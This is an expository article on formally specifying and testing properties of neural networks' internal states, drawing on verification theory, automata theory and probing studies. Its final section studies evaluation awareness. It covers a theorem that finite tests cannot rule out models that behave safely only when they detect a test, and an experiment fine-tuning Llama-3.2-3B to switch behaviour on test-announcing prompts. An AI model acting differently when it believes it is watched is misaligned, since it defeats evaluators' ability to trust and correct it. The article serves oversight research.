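# Formal specification of properties of neural network internal states

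## What is a formal specification of a neural network's internal state?

A formal specification states a property that a system must have, in a language with a fixed grammar and meaning, so that a program can check whether the system has it. Computer scientists have worked for decades on ways to check ordinary programs against such specifications. Their work on neural networks is more recent and has mostly dealt with properties of inputs and outputs, such as that a slight change to a picture must not change its label. A specification of a network's internal state deals with the numbers that the network computes between its input and its output.

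### Layers, activations and a small network

A neural network is a chain of computations, called layers, on lists of numbers. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, defines a layer by a table of weights W, a list of biases b and an activation function f. The layer takes a list x and returns f(Wx + b). Each unit in the layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its own weights, adds the products and its bias, and usually applies f to that total alone. The units' outputs form the next layer's input. Training sets the weights and biases from examples, so nobody writes down beforehand what a particular unit is for.

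Hidden layers are the layers between a network's input and output. A unit's activation is the number it produces for a given input, and the activations at one or more hidden layers for that input form an internal state. Language models process text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and have an internal state at every token.

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is a very common activation function. It leaves a positive number as it is and replaces any other number with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes it as turning on or off depending on its input. A unit is on when its activation is positive and off when it is zero.

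Network A is about the smallest network that shows everything needed here. It takes one number x between −10 and 10 and computes

h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(−x), y = h1 + h2.

The network computes the absolute value of x. For x = 3, the internal state is (3, 0) and the output is 3. For x = −4, the internal state is (0, 4) and the output is 4.

### What a specification consists of

The syntax of a specification language determines which strings of symbols are formulas. For network A, the language might have the variables x, h1, h2 and y, comparisons between numbers, and the words "and", "or", "not" and "if". The meaning of the language is a rule that makes each formula true or false for each input. A basic true-or-false statement such as "h1 > 0" is called a predicate, and this one is true at x = 3 because h1 is then 3. A specification also has a scope, which is the set of inputs or internal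 states it covers. The network satisfies the specification if the formula is true everywhere in the scope, so a single exception, called a counterexample, means that the network violates it.

Whether a property holds can depend on its scope, the set of inputs it covers. "At least one hidden unit is on" is false of network A because no hidden unit is on at x = 0, but it is true if the scope excludes zero. "y is at most 10" is true for x between −10 and 10 but false at x = 11.

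Three properties of network A, each with all x from −10 to 10 as its scope, will serve as examples:

- the output property: y is never negative;
- the exclusion property: h1 and h2 are never both positive;
- the sign property: h2 is positive exactly when x is negative.

The output property is behavioural because it depends only on the output the network gives for each input. The exclusion and sign properties are internal because they are stated in terms of hidden activations. Checking the possible signs of x proves all three properties.

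| Case | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| x > 0 | x, positive | 0 | x, positive |
| x = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x < 0 | 0 | −x, positive | −x, positive |

No row has a negative y or two positive hidden units, and h2 is positive only in the row for negative x. Together the rows cover infinitely many inputs, so checking them is a proof rather than a long test.

Suppose we swap the two hidden units, so that h1 = ReLU(−x) and h2 = ReLU(x). Every output stays the same, so every behavioural property does too. The exclusion property also still holds, but the sign property becomes false.

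### How the standard definition left the internals out

Albarghouthi starts from the observation that nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat correctly. Full correctness is therefore out of reach for most networks, and what remains is to specify particular desirable properties, such as robustness to small changes of the input. He writes them in a form that goes back to Hoare's logic of programs from 1969: a precondition on the inputs, a call to the network, and a postcondition on what comes back. The output property of network A would read

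{ −10 ≤ x ≤ 10 } r ← A(x) { r ≥ 0 }.

Albarghouthi deliberately leaves h2 unnamed in this notation, explaining that properties dictate input–output behaviour but "not the internals of the network". Other work also limits specifications to external behaviour. *SpecRepair* (2021) defines a specification as a collection of pairs, each made of a set of inputs and the set in which their outputs must lie. *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020) defines a property specification as a precise formal statement of "the expected system behavior". Bollig's language has only one predicate about networks, which states that a network gives output y on input x.

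The language in which users write properties has no words for hidden activations, though no technical obstacle prevents it from having them. To check a property, Albarghouthi translates the whole network into a formula in which every unit has its own variable. For the first hidden unit of network A, the translation is "if x > 0 then h1 = x, and if x ≤ 0 then h1 = 0". The formula that the checking program receives therefore already includes the hidden activations. The user's language probably leaves them out because inputs and outputs come with human meanings (a distance, a speed, an instruction to turn left) and hidden units do not.

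### Proving, testing and monitoring

A verifier is a program that either proves a specification over its whole scope or returns a counterexample, though in practice it may run out of time first. It usually works by searching for an input that violates the specification. For the exclusion property, it checks whether any x makes both h1 and h2 positive. Since h1 is positive only if x > 0 and h2 is positive only if x < 0, no x satisfies both constraints. The verifier therefore reports that the constraints have no solution, which proves the property.

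Testing runs the network on finitely many inputs. In network A, y is either zero or at least 1 for all 21 whole numbers from −10 to 10, but not for x = 0.5. More tests would probably have found this exception, but no finite number of tests rules out exceptions between the inputs tried.

*Monitoring Data Minimisation* (2018) describes a monitor as a program that decides whether the current execution satisfies a property, without influencing that execution. A monitor proves nothing about other runs. *Runtime Verification Based on Executable Models* (2013) places the technique between proof and testing because it works with concrete runs, as testing does, but checks them against a formal statement. A monitor for the exclusion property would compare two numbers with zero every time network A runs.

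*Topological Run-time Monitoring for Complex Systems* (2019) notes that the properties a monitor can check at run time are a strict subset of those a verifier can check exhaustively. For example, a monitor that sees only the current run cannot check the property "Network A gives the same output for x and for −x", because it concerns two runs. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) adds that a monitor may need an alarm threshold that engineers can only set from data, and that calibrating the threshold this way does not make it a formal guarantee.

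The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) lists the weaknesses of testing, verification and monitoring. Testing gives no formal guarantees. Verification does, but it scales badly and often cannot handle properties that have no mathematical form. Monitoring lacks ground truth at run time, since nobody has labelled the image a camera has just taken. Internal properties that mention only activations avoid this last problem, because the monitor can read h1 and h2 directly. The problem returns when a formula is meant to track something in the world, such as whether a sentence is true.

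### Why anyone would want internal properties

Participants at the same workshop argued that a model that makes a correct prediction for the wrong reasons should count as unsafe. No behavioural property can distinguish two models that give the same outputs for every input, even if only one of them has the right reasons. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore suggests that evaluators record internal activations alongside inputs and outputs, but it does not claim that current tools can read those activations well enough to provide robust guarantees.

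Explaining a single decision is a more modest aim. In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) look for rules of the form "if these hidden units are on and those are off, the network gives this output". In network A, "if h1 is off and h2 is on, then y = −x" is such a rule. Unlike the common heat maps that mark the important pixels of one image, the rule covers a whole class of inputs, and one can prove it. They concede that such an explanation is useful only if people can understand it. In network A, the sign property makes the rule understandable because it ties "h2 is on" to "x is negative", but an image classifier doesn't come with a similar translation of its hidden units into terms people understand.

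Internal properties can also break a proof into parts. Suppose we want to prove that y is at most 10 in network A. Bounding each hidden unit separately gives a range of 0 to 10 for both, which proves only that y ≤ 20. Under the exclusion property, one of the two units is always zero, so y ≤ 10. Gopinath and colleagues did the same with a network for preventing collisions between drones, which has six hidden layers of 50 units. They wanted to prove that it advises "clear of conflict" throughout a certain region of inputs with a distant intruder. Checking the claim directly took about 31 minutes. They then found a pattern of active and inactive units at the fifth layer, proved in two minutes that every input in the region produces the pattern, and proved in five more that the pattern guarantees the advice. Learning candidate patterns for all the layers had taken about four and a half minutes,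 which brings the total to about eleven and a half. For two harder claims about the same network, no single pattern covered the region, and in one case nearly a third of the relevant training inputs were left out.

Hidden activations are attractive for monitoring because they are available before anyone knows whether the output was right, but the evidence for using them this way is mixed. In *Prophecy*, Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025) learned rules meant to flag errors by CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, when it sorted pictures of cars and trucks. One rule put thresholds on three of the 263,168 activations at a middle layer. CLIP had misclassified every training image that met the thresholds, but only 36 per cent of the held-out images that met them, and the rule caught just 8 per cent of the held-out errors. A monitor would check this rule correctly on every run but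 would still be a poor guide to whether CLIP was wrong.

Claims about what a model represents usually rest on evidence from a probe, a small model trained to read a given piece of information from activations while the network's own weights stay fixed. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives the standard linear form, in which the probe computes scores Wh + b from the activations h, using its own weights W and biases b. A probe for the sign of x in network A could compute h2 − h1 and output "negative" when the result is above zero. The table of cases proves that this probe is correct for every input.

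For large language models, researchers report accuracy figures instead. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Bürger and colleagues recorded the activations of Llama-3-8B, a relatively small one, while it processed true and false statements. After some intermediate processing, a linear classifier on the layer 12 activations distinguished true from false statements with 94 per cent accuracy on a test set of unambiguous cases. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), experimenters inject one of nine sentences into a model's activations and use a probe to identify the sentence from the model's state at the last token of the prompt. They also record which of the nine the model itself picks, so its answers can be compared with what the probe reads from its internal state.

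These accuracies are test results in the sense given above, so they don't guarantee that the probe will classify the next statement correctly. They also don't show that the model uses the information. A probe can determine without error whether x exceeds 5 by checking whether h1 exceeds 5, although network A's computation doesn't use that threshold. *Understanding Large Language Models* concludes from the 94 per cent accuracy that the model is "determining the truth of a statement" by its middle layers, which seems to me a stronger conclusion than the figure supports.

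Gopinath and colleagues point out in *Prophecy* that probing needs a separate step, such as an intervention on the activations, to establish a causal link with the output. Engineers still use probes. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers first used probing to find out what information can be read from which parts of a network, and have since used it to build monitors for misuse and deception.

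### A state, a region of states, and a computation

Some internal properties concern a single state. For example, "h2 is positive" is true of the state (0, 4), which network A reaches at x = −4, and running the network once on that input is enough to check this.

Others concern a region, such as all states in which h1 is zero and h2 is positive. "Everywhere in this region, y = h2" covers infinitely many states and needs a proof. The scope of such a claim matters because a region may contain states that no input produces, such as (4, 3) in network A. If a verifier lets h1 and h2 take any non-negative values, it will return (4, 3) as a counterexample to the exclusion property, even though no input makes the network violate that property. The output property holds under either scope, since the sum of two non-negative numbers is never negative.

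A property of the computation concerns how one state produces the next. For example, Network A adds its hidden activations, h1 and h2, to produce its output y. No number of recorded runs could establish this, because one of the two activations is always zero, so their sum always equals the larger one. To tell whether the network outputs the sum or the larger activation, someone has to set the activations by hand to a state such as (4, 3) and see whether the output is 7 or 4.

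## Which internal differences can behaviour reveal?

If a tester could run a network on every input in its scope and record every output, the tester could determine whether the network has any given behavioural property. The tester could determine from those outputs whether it has a given internal property only if all networks that give the same outputs on those inputs have the property, or all of them lack it.

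Network A has such a rival. Network B also takes a number x from −10 to 10, and it computes

g1 = ReLU(x), g2 = ReLU(x + 10), y = 2·g1 − g2 + 10.

In this range x + 10 is never negative, so g2 equals x + 10 and the output reduces to 2·ReLU(x) − x. That equals x when x is positive and −x when x is negative, so B computes the absolute value, as A does.

| Input | State of A | Output of A | State of B | Output of B |
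|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = −3 | (0, 3) | 0 + 3 = 3 | (0, 7) | 0 − 7 + 10 = 3 |
| x = 4 | (4, 0) | 4 + 0 = 4 | (4, 14) | 8 − 14 + 10 = 4 |

No unit in B is positive exactly when x is negative. The first is positive when x is positive, and the second is positive at every x above −10 (although comparing g2 with 10 would still recover the sign of x). The statement "some hidden unit is positive exactly when x is negative" is therefore true of A and false of B, and no test between −10 and 10 can establish it. The same goes for "the two hidden units are never both positive", which fails in B at x = 4.

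A wider scope would distinguish these two networks. At x = −12, A outputs 12, while both of B's units are off and B outputs 10. But no scope would distinguish A from the version with its hidden units swapped, because the two give the same output for every input.

A tester can infer more from the outputs by knowing how the network is built. Suppose the tester knows that the network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and that its output is a weighted sum of those units plus a constant. The graph of the absolute value has a corner at x = 0. If no hidden unit switched on or off there, the output near zero would follow a straight line, so at least one unit must switch at x = 0. In A both units do, and in B the first one does. This conclusion about the hidden layer depends on both the outputs and the assumption about the network's design.

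### Machines with memory

Networks A and B process each input independently of earlier ones. But a language model's next output depends on all the text so far, and many other systems also carry a state from one step to the next. Edward Moore worked out what experiments can show about such systems in his 1956 paper "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines" ("Gedanken-experiment" means thought experiment). His machines have finitely many states, take one input symbol at a time, and display an output symbol that depends on the current state. The experimenter chooses the inputs and watches the display but cannot look inside the machine. Following Moore, *Inexhaustible uncertainty* defines two states as indistinguishable if every experiment has the same outcome whichever of the two the machine starts in.

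Moore proved that no finite experiment can uniquely identify a machine. For any machine and any finite experiment, there is another machine that would have produced the same results but that some further experiment would distinguish from the first. This is because, if the longest run in the experiment has k steps, a second machine can imitate the first for k steps and do something different at step k + 1. The second machine needs extra states to count the steps.

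He also proved that an experimenter can know a machine's complete design, and know that all its states are distinguishable, and still have no way to find out which state it started in. Take a machine with four states, P, Q, R and S, that displays 1 in state S and 0 in the others. It has two inputs:

| Current state | After input a | After input b |
|---|---|---|
| P | S | R |
| Q | P | R |
| R | S | S |
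| S | Q | Q |

Any two of these states are distinguishable. For example, input b separates P from R, because the display then shows 0 in one case and 1 in the other. But suppose the display shows 0 at the start and the experimenter has only one copy of the machine. If the first input is a, P and R both lead to S, and no later input can reveal which of them the machine started in. If the first input is b, the same problem arises for P and Q, which both lead to R. The first input therefore destroys some information about the starting state. The current state is easier to find, because the displays before and after a single input a always determine it.

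The difficulty disappears if the experimenter can restart the machine and try *a* on one run and *b* on another. People testing a language model can usually do this by starting the same conversation again, but they may not be able to with a deployed agent that has a lasting memory.

### States defined by what can follow them

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the late 1950s, shows how to construct a machine's states from which sequences of symbols it accepts and which it rejects. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) relies on a form of the theorem in which two sequences are equivalent if every possible continuation is either accepted after both or rejected after both. A finite machine can recognise a set of sequences exactly when the number of equivalence classes is finite. The smallest such machine has one state for each class, and for any two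 of its states, some continuation is accepted from one and rejected from the other.

For example, let a sequence of 0s and 1s be acceptable if it contains an even number of 1s. The sequences "1" and "010" are equivalent because, if the same digits are added to the end of each, both results have an odd number of 1s or both have an even number. The sequences "1" and "11" are not equivalent. There are two classes, so two states are enough.

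Any deterministic machine that does this job must be in different states after "1" and after "11", or it would give both the same verdict. Behaviour therefore shows which differences between past inputs the system has to preserve, but it doesn't prove that the system preserves only those. A machine that counts the 1s modulo four passes all the same tests with four states. Network A also keeps more than its output requires, because its state is (3, 0) at x = 3 and (0, 3) at x = −3, but its output is 3 in both cases. The theorem also doesn't cover how a system encodes the differences it preserves, and an internal specification is often entirely about that encoding.

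### What a logic of behaviour can express

Computer scientists use labelled transition systems to model systems that can respond to the same action in several ways. A labelled transition system consists of states and labelled steps between them. Hennessy–Milner logic is a small language for describing these systems. *Hennessy-Milner Logic in CSLib, the Lean Computer Science Library* (Montesi, Peressotti and Rademaker, 2026) gives a version whose formulas contain only "true", "false", "and", "or" and two operators. The formula ⟨a⟩φ holds in a state if some step labelled a leads from it to a state where φ holds, and [a]φ holds if every step labelled a from that state leads to one where φ holds.

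Two machines each have buttons a, b and c. On the first, pressing a always unlocks both b and c. On the second, pressing a sometimes unlocks both and sometimes unlocks only c. Logs of successful presses contain the same sequences for both machines: a alone, a then b, and a then c. The formula [a]⟨b⟩true means that b is always available after a is pressed, so it is true of the first machine and false of the second. This counts as a difference in behaviour only if the permitted tests let the tester see that b is locked.

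The matching notion of behavioural equivalence is bisimilarity. Two states are bisimilar if each can match the other's steps indefinitely. Whenever one takes a step, the other can take a step with the same label, and the two resulting states are again bisimilar. By the Hennessy–Milner theorem, two states satisfy exactly the same formulas of the logic if and only if they are bisimilar, provided the system is image-finite, meaning that from any state each label leads to only finitely many next states.

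The proof uses the condition to keep formulas finite. Suppose the first state can take a step labelled a to some state t, and the second state's a steps lead only to states that differ from t. For each of those states, pick a formula that is true of t and false of that state. Joining these formulas with "and" and putting ⟨a⟩ in front gives one formula that is true of the first state and false of the second. With infinitely many next states, the joined formula would be infinitely long, which the language doesn't allow. A standard example compares a state from which the label a leads to chains of every finite length with a state that has all of those and one endless chain as well. The two aren't bisimilar, but no formula distinguishes them, because each formula depends only on a fixed number of steps, and over that many steps a long enough finite chain matches the endless one.

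Networks A and B can be described this way. A step labelled with the input leads to a hidden state, and a step labelled with the output leads on from there. Each input leads to exactly one hidden state, so the condition holds. After the input 4, each network has one possible step, labelled 4. Their hidden states, (4, 0) and (4, 14), are therefore bisimilar and satisfy the same formulas. In general, a logic whose predicates mention only observable behaviour cannot distinguish behaviourally equivalent states, however long its formulas are.

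Predicates about hidden variables remove this limit. *Library-Grade Modal Logic* (Girlando and Montesi, 2026) formalises a logic whose formulas can contain basic statements, with a rule that fixes the states in which each one is true. Hennessy–Milner logic is a special case of this logic. If one basic statement is "the second hidden unit is positive", it is false of network A and true of network B after the input 4. Evaluating this statement requires reading the activations. The extra power comes from that access, and a more complex formula about inputs and outputs would not provide it.

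### Why complete test suites need a bound on the number of states

M. P. Vasilevskii in 1973 and Tsun Chow in 1978 showed that, despite Moore's result about finite experiments, a finite list of tests can prove a machine correct if the tester knows a limit on its number of states. Suppose the specification is itself a machine with n states, all distinguishable, and the tester knows that the machine under test has at most m. If that machine is deterministic and the tester can reset it, there is a finite list of tests that only a behaviourally equivalent machine can pass.

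Each test has three parts. The first takes the machine through one of the transitions in the specification. The second is any sequence of up to m − n further inputs. The third comes from a set of input sequences chosen so that any two states of the specification give different outputs on at least one of the sequences. Together, the tests check that every transition works and ends in the right state, even if the machine has m − n states that aren't in the specification.

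Without the bound, no test length would be enough, because the machine could always contain one more counter. The number of test sequences rises steeply with the number of extra states allowed. With two input symbols and 20 extra states, the middle part alone runs through about 2.1 million sequences.

A language model's state consists of finitely many numbers with finitely many digits, so the number of possible states is bounded, but the bound is too large to be useful in practice. One layer with 4,096 activations of 16 bits each could in principle be in any of 2^65,536 states at a single token. Even a simple departure from the specification can be hard to find by testing. If a model departs from it only after one particular phrase of five tokens, and its vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the tester has about 3 × 10^23 phrases to try. Finding the departure is harder still if the model can recognise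 that it is being tested.

### Testing for states that should be the same

The theorems above assume perfect knowledge of behaviour. Vafa, Chen and colleagues turned the Myhill–Nerode theorem into a practical test for models that generate sequences. The test requires knowing the machine that defines which sequences are valid.

The usual test checks whether the model's next token is legal. In theory this is enough, since a model that gets exactly the right set of next tokens after every sequence also gets every longer continuation right. But a model can be nearly right about next tokens and still represent the states badly. Vafa and colleagues show this with a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. A model that picks one of the seven columns at random, regardless of the position, always makes a legal move when no column is full. With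 1,000 rows, no column is full in more than 99 per cent of positions.

They therefore compare longer continuations in two ways. The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same true state and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. It samples 30 complete continuations after the first sequence, and the model fails if it rejects any of them after the second. The distinction test takes two different states and looks for the shortest continuations that separate them. Precision is the share of the model's separating continuations that actually separate the states, and recall is the share of the true separating continuations that the model gets right.

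The main experiment used transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They were trained on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model learned from shortest paths, one from shortest paths with varying traffic, and one from random walks. The experiment also tested whether a probe could read the current intersection from the last layer's activations.

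| Training data | Legal next turn | Intersection read by probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Paths with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Models with low scores also tended to be fragile. The model trained on shortest paths produced valid routes 99 per cent of the time without interference, but only 8 per cent of the time when the researchers replaced a random 10 per cent of its turns with other legal ones. The model trained on random walks still produced valid routes almost every time under the same test.

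A failed comparison in the compression test proves an internal difference. The weights are the same in both runs, so if the later probabilities differ, the activations after the two routes must also have differed in a way that affects the output. A passed comparison proves much less, since it rests on 30 samples. A model that went wrong on 2 per cent of continuations, independently of one another, would still fail about 45 per cent of the comparisons, so a score of 0.50 might reflect scattered errors more than a badly confused map. Vafa and colleagues checked something close to this by reconstructing one street map from the random-walk model's routes and another from true routes corrupted at the model's own error rate. The map from the corrupted routes was much closer to the real one.

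The probe could read the correct intersection from the activations more than 90 per cent of the time, yet the models often treated two routes to the same place as if they led to different places. This behaviour showed that the models were not using the information in the way the probe's accuracy might have suggested.

Training data mattered in the board game Othello too. A transformer trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 on compression and at least 0.99 on both distinction measures, while one trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression. The researchers also gave seating puzzles to language models available in 2024. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression. Those models are long out of date, but the method doesn't depend on them.

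### Further training as a test

So far the tester has only run the network. A tester who can also train it a little can observe another kind of behaviour, and this kind distinguishes network A from network B.

Suppose one step of gradient descent adjusts the weights from the hidden units to the output, using the single example x = 4 with a target output of 5. Each weight changes in proportion to its unit's activation, so with a step size of 0.001 the changes are 0.004 and 0 in network A, and 0.004 and 0.014 in network B. At x = −3, A still gives 3, but B now gives 0 − 0.986 × 7 + 10 = 3.098. The update changed B's output at −3 because B's second unit is active at both inputs, while neither of A's units is. Training doesn't reveal every internal difference, though. A and its swapped version keep giving the same outputs under the same training, because each unit's weights change in the same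 way as its counterpart's.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, use training in this way to study much larger networks. They repeatedly train a model on small artificial datasets in which the answer depends only on the true state, then look at how it generalises to new inputs. If the model organises its inputs by the true state, it should give the same answer to two inputs in the same state and usually different answers to inputs in different states.

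In one experiment, researchers trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planetary orbits. It predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would mean it accounted for all the variation). They then trained it further to predict the force on a planet. The formulas that best summarised its answers did not resemble Newton's law of gravitation, and they differed across five samples of solar systems. A comparison model with access to the true masses, velocities and positions recovered the correct law each time.

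In Othello, sequence models chose legal moves about 90 per cent of the time or better but made little use of the board when they learned new tasks. The transformer scored 0.70 for treating equal boards alike, against 0.71 for a transformer that started from random weights. Four other kinds of network improved on this score with training. When Vafa and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board with the same legal moves as the true one. Across all the networks, answers were more alike for boards with the same legal moves than for boards with different legal moves. In Myhill–Nerode terms, the networks partly merged states whose legal moves differ only later in the game.

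The method reveals which internal similarities shape new learning, an internal difference that ordinary testing can miss completely. It doesn't prove that the distinctions are absent from the activations, because a network may hold information that a small amount of further training doesn't pick up.

### Recovering a model of the world from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that behaviour can reveal a good deal if a system is competent at enough tasks. Their agent receives a goal and chooses actions in an environment with finitely many states. They define a world model as an estimate of the probability P that a given action, taken in a given state, leads to a given next state.

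The assumptions are demanding. The agent sees the environment's full state, can get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions. The probabilities never change, and the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation. It must also be competent at all goals that combine up to n steps in sequence, in the sense that its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. Under these conditions, its choices alone determine an estimate of every P with an error of at most

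√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 when n = 51 and about 0.03 when n = 501.

In this procedure, the tester gives the agent an either-or goal, such as making a certain transition happen either at most 20 times in 50 attempts or more than 20 times. A competent agent pursues the likelier alternative, so its action reveals which one that is. The tester varies the threshold to find where the choice flips, which gives an estimate of the transition's probability. However, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results may reveal nothing about these probabilities, even if it is perfect.

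They also tried the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents that violated the competence assumption by failing completely at some goals. The average error was still low and shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the environment or act at random.

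The theorem is compatible with the incoherent street maps because those models had only one kind of goal, to reach a given destination, whereas the theorem requires competence at goals that combine several steps in sequence. But the proof shows less about the inside of an agent than the paper's title suggests. The world model is "in" the agent in the sense that anyone could compute it from the agent's choices. A table that listed the right action for every goal and situation would contain it just as much as a network that simulated the consequences of each action. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show how the agent uses the model, or whether it uses it for planning. Their procedure also recovers the true probabilities of the environment, which may differ from the agent's own estimates. Recovering those estimates requires assuming that the agent has a world model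 and acts almost consistently with it.

### States that differ only later

A final case combines theory about behaviour with an examination of internal states. Consider a source that repeatedly produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. An observer who doesn't know where in the cycle the source began sees two digits. If they are 0 and then 1, the next digit must be the random one. If they are 1 and then 0, the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. Either way, the observer should give 0 and 1 equal chances of coming next. But the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has only a 25 per cent chance of being 0 in the second.

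A model that predicts such a source as well as possible must preserve this difference, even though it does not affect the next prediction. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for such differences in trained transformers. A belief state, as they use the term, is a list of probabilities, one for each hidden state the source might be in. The theory of optimal prediction determines the correct list after any sequence of tokens, so the researchers knew in advance what to look for.

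One of their sources produces two random digits and then a third that depends on whether the first two are equal. It has 36 belief states, many of which share a next-token prediction. The researchers fitted a linear map from the transformer's activations to the correct probabilities, then compared the distances between belief states with the distances between their representations in the network. The two agreed closely (R² = 0.95), while distances between next-token predictions explained much less of the pattern (R² = 0.31). The full arrangement appeared only when they combined the activations of all layers, so a specification that mentioned only the last layer would have missed it.

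These sources were tiny, with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, and Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the transformers use the representation to update their predictions. They also report that a transformer with hand-chosen weights predicts the source with 36 belief states perfectly but doesn't represent those states linearly, so the arrangement can't be derived from behaviour.

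## What can a finite evaluation show about a model that may recognise it?

Evaluators see a language model's outputs on perhaps a few thousand of its possible inputs, and from these they must infer how it will behave with millions of users. The inference is riskier if the model's behaviour depends on signs that someone is testing it. Researchers call this dependence evaluation awareness, and the term implies nothing about consciousness.

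### The verifiability argument

Santos-Grueiro (2026) states the problem formally in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. An evaluation regime E is a testing procedure, such as a benchmark, that covers a finite set of conversations H_E. A hypothesis θ specifies the probability π(a | h, z) that the model gives response a after any possible conversation h, tested or not, when the evaluation signal is z. The hypothesis space Θ contains all the hypotheses under consideration. The evaluation signal is any information available to the model that correlates with being in a test, which may be just the layout of the prompt.

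Two hypotheses are behaviourally equivalent under E if they give every possible test record the same probability. The hypotheses equivalent to the true one form its indistinguishability set, and a test record can at best narrow the possibilities to that set.

The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The evaluator observes behaviour only in the conversations in H_E.
2. Θ includes hypotheses whose responses depend on the evaluation signal.
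3. Θ includes two hypotheses that respond identically throughout H_E and differently in some conversation outside it.

Therefore, no test using regime E can distinguish those two hypotheses. To prove this, Santos-Grueiro writes the probability of a test record as a product of the probabilities of the evaluator's messages and the model's responses, averaged over the values of the signal. The two hypotheses agree on every response in H_E, so every factor is the same for both, and the record has the same probability under each.

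The conclusion follows almost immediately from the third assumption, that the hypothesis space contains models that agree on the test and differ elsewhere. This assumption would fail if, for example, an evaluator knew that a model followed one of ten rules, and each pair of rules disagreed on some test. The tests would then identify the rule.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the theorem with simulated agents that must cross a grid containing lava. In the test layouts, guardrails always surround the bridge. The first agent avoids lava everywhere. The second avoids it when guardrails are dense but otherwise takes a risky shortcut. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first failed 0.009 per cent of the time and the second 0.008 per cent. In a simulated deployment where the guardrails were present only half the time, the rates were 0.024 per cent for the first and 48.4 per cent for the second.

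### A language model trained to switch

To show that a language model can behave like the second agent, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, to give one harmless label when an opening message announced a test and another when it announced ordinary use. On new prompts with the same opening messages, the model gave the intended label every time. An evaluator who saw only the test condition would have had no sign of the other behaviour.

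Santos-Grueiro then reworded the opening messages while keeping their meaning. The model gave the intended label in 15.9 per cent of 2,880 cases, down from 100 per cent. Santos-Grueiro calls this drop a "policy risk gap" of 0.84 and takes it to mean that the model selected a different policy in about 84 per cent of cases.

I don't think the detailed counts support that reading. The model produced the test label for 458 of 1,440 reworded test messages and no valid label for the other 982. It produced the deployment label for only one of 1,440 reworded deployment messages. Rewording mostly broke the output format and almost eliminated the switch to deployment behaviour. The model had learned to respond to particular wording and had no general ability to recognise tests. The experiment still proves that a model can pass a fixed test perfectly and behave differently outside it.

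### What evaluation awareness adds to ordinary uncertainty

Much of the theorem is a familiar point about finite data. Infinitely many curves pass through any ten points, and Moore's machines can depart from their specification one step after an experiment ends. The proof does not use the second assumption, that responses may depend on the evaluation signal. A model that simply fails on prompts longer than any in the test would also satisfy the other two assumptions.

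Evaluation awareness makes the third assumption more plausible and changes how useful further testing is. Each new batch of varied tests might catch a failure that occurs on an odd assortment of inputs, but no number of recognisable tests can reveal a failure that occurs only when the model detects no sign of a test.

Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far behaviour can differ. Let R be the regime, test or deployment, with equal probability, and let Z be everything the model observes. Let V be the largest difference between the two regimes in the probability of any set of responses. Then

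V ≤ √(2·I(Z; R)),

where I(Z; R) measures how much the observations reveal about the regime. It is zero if they reveal nothing and about 0.69 if they settle the matter. A value of 0.005 allows a difference of up to 10 percentage points. To keep the difference below a tenth of a point, the value would have to be at most 0.0000005. So more realistic tests do limit how differently a model can behave, but I doubt that anyone could make them realistic enough for this bound to exclude rare failures.

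Tests can be very informative even though, by the theorem, they cannot identify a unique hypothesis. Suppose an evaluator thinks it 60 per cent likely that a model is safe everywhere, 39 per cent likely that it is unsafe even in tests, and 1 per cent likely that it is safe only in tests. If the tests catch every model of the second kind and this one passes, the probability that it is safe everywhere rises to 60/61, or about 98 per cent. But the tests do not change the 60-to-1 ratio between the two remaining possibilities, so the evaluator needs some other reason to believe that ratio.

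One candidate is that training favours simple behaviour, and a rule for switching adds complexity. Santos-Grueiro replies that ordinary fine-tuning on about 1,500 examples taught Llama to switch. But those examples directly rewarded switching. The experiment shows that a network can easily learn such a rule, but it doesn't estimate how often training produces one when switching isn't directly rewarded.

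Random sampling from deployment is a better reply. If an evaluator inspects n randomly chosen real conversations, the model has no sign of which ones were chosen, and none contains a failure, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, however complicated the model is. Ten deployment runs of the shortcut-taking agent would include at least one failure more than 99.8 per cent of the time. But the method depends on someone recognising failures, and the evidence arrives only after release and covers only deployment as it was when sampled. Even 3,000 conversations without a failure are weak evidence against a disaster that occurs once in ten million.

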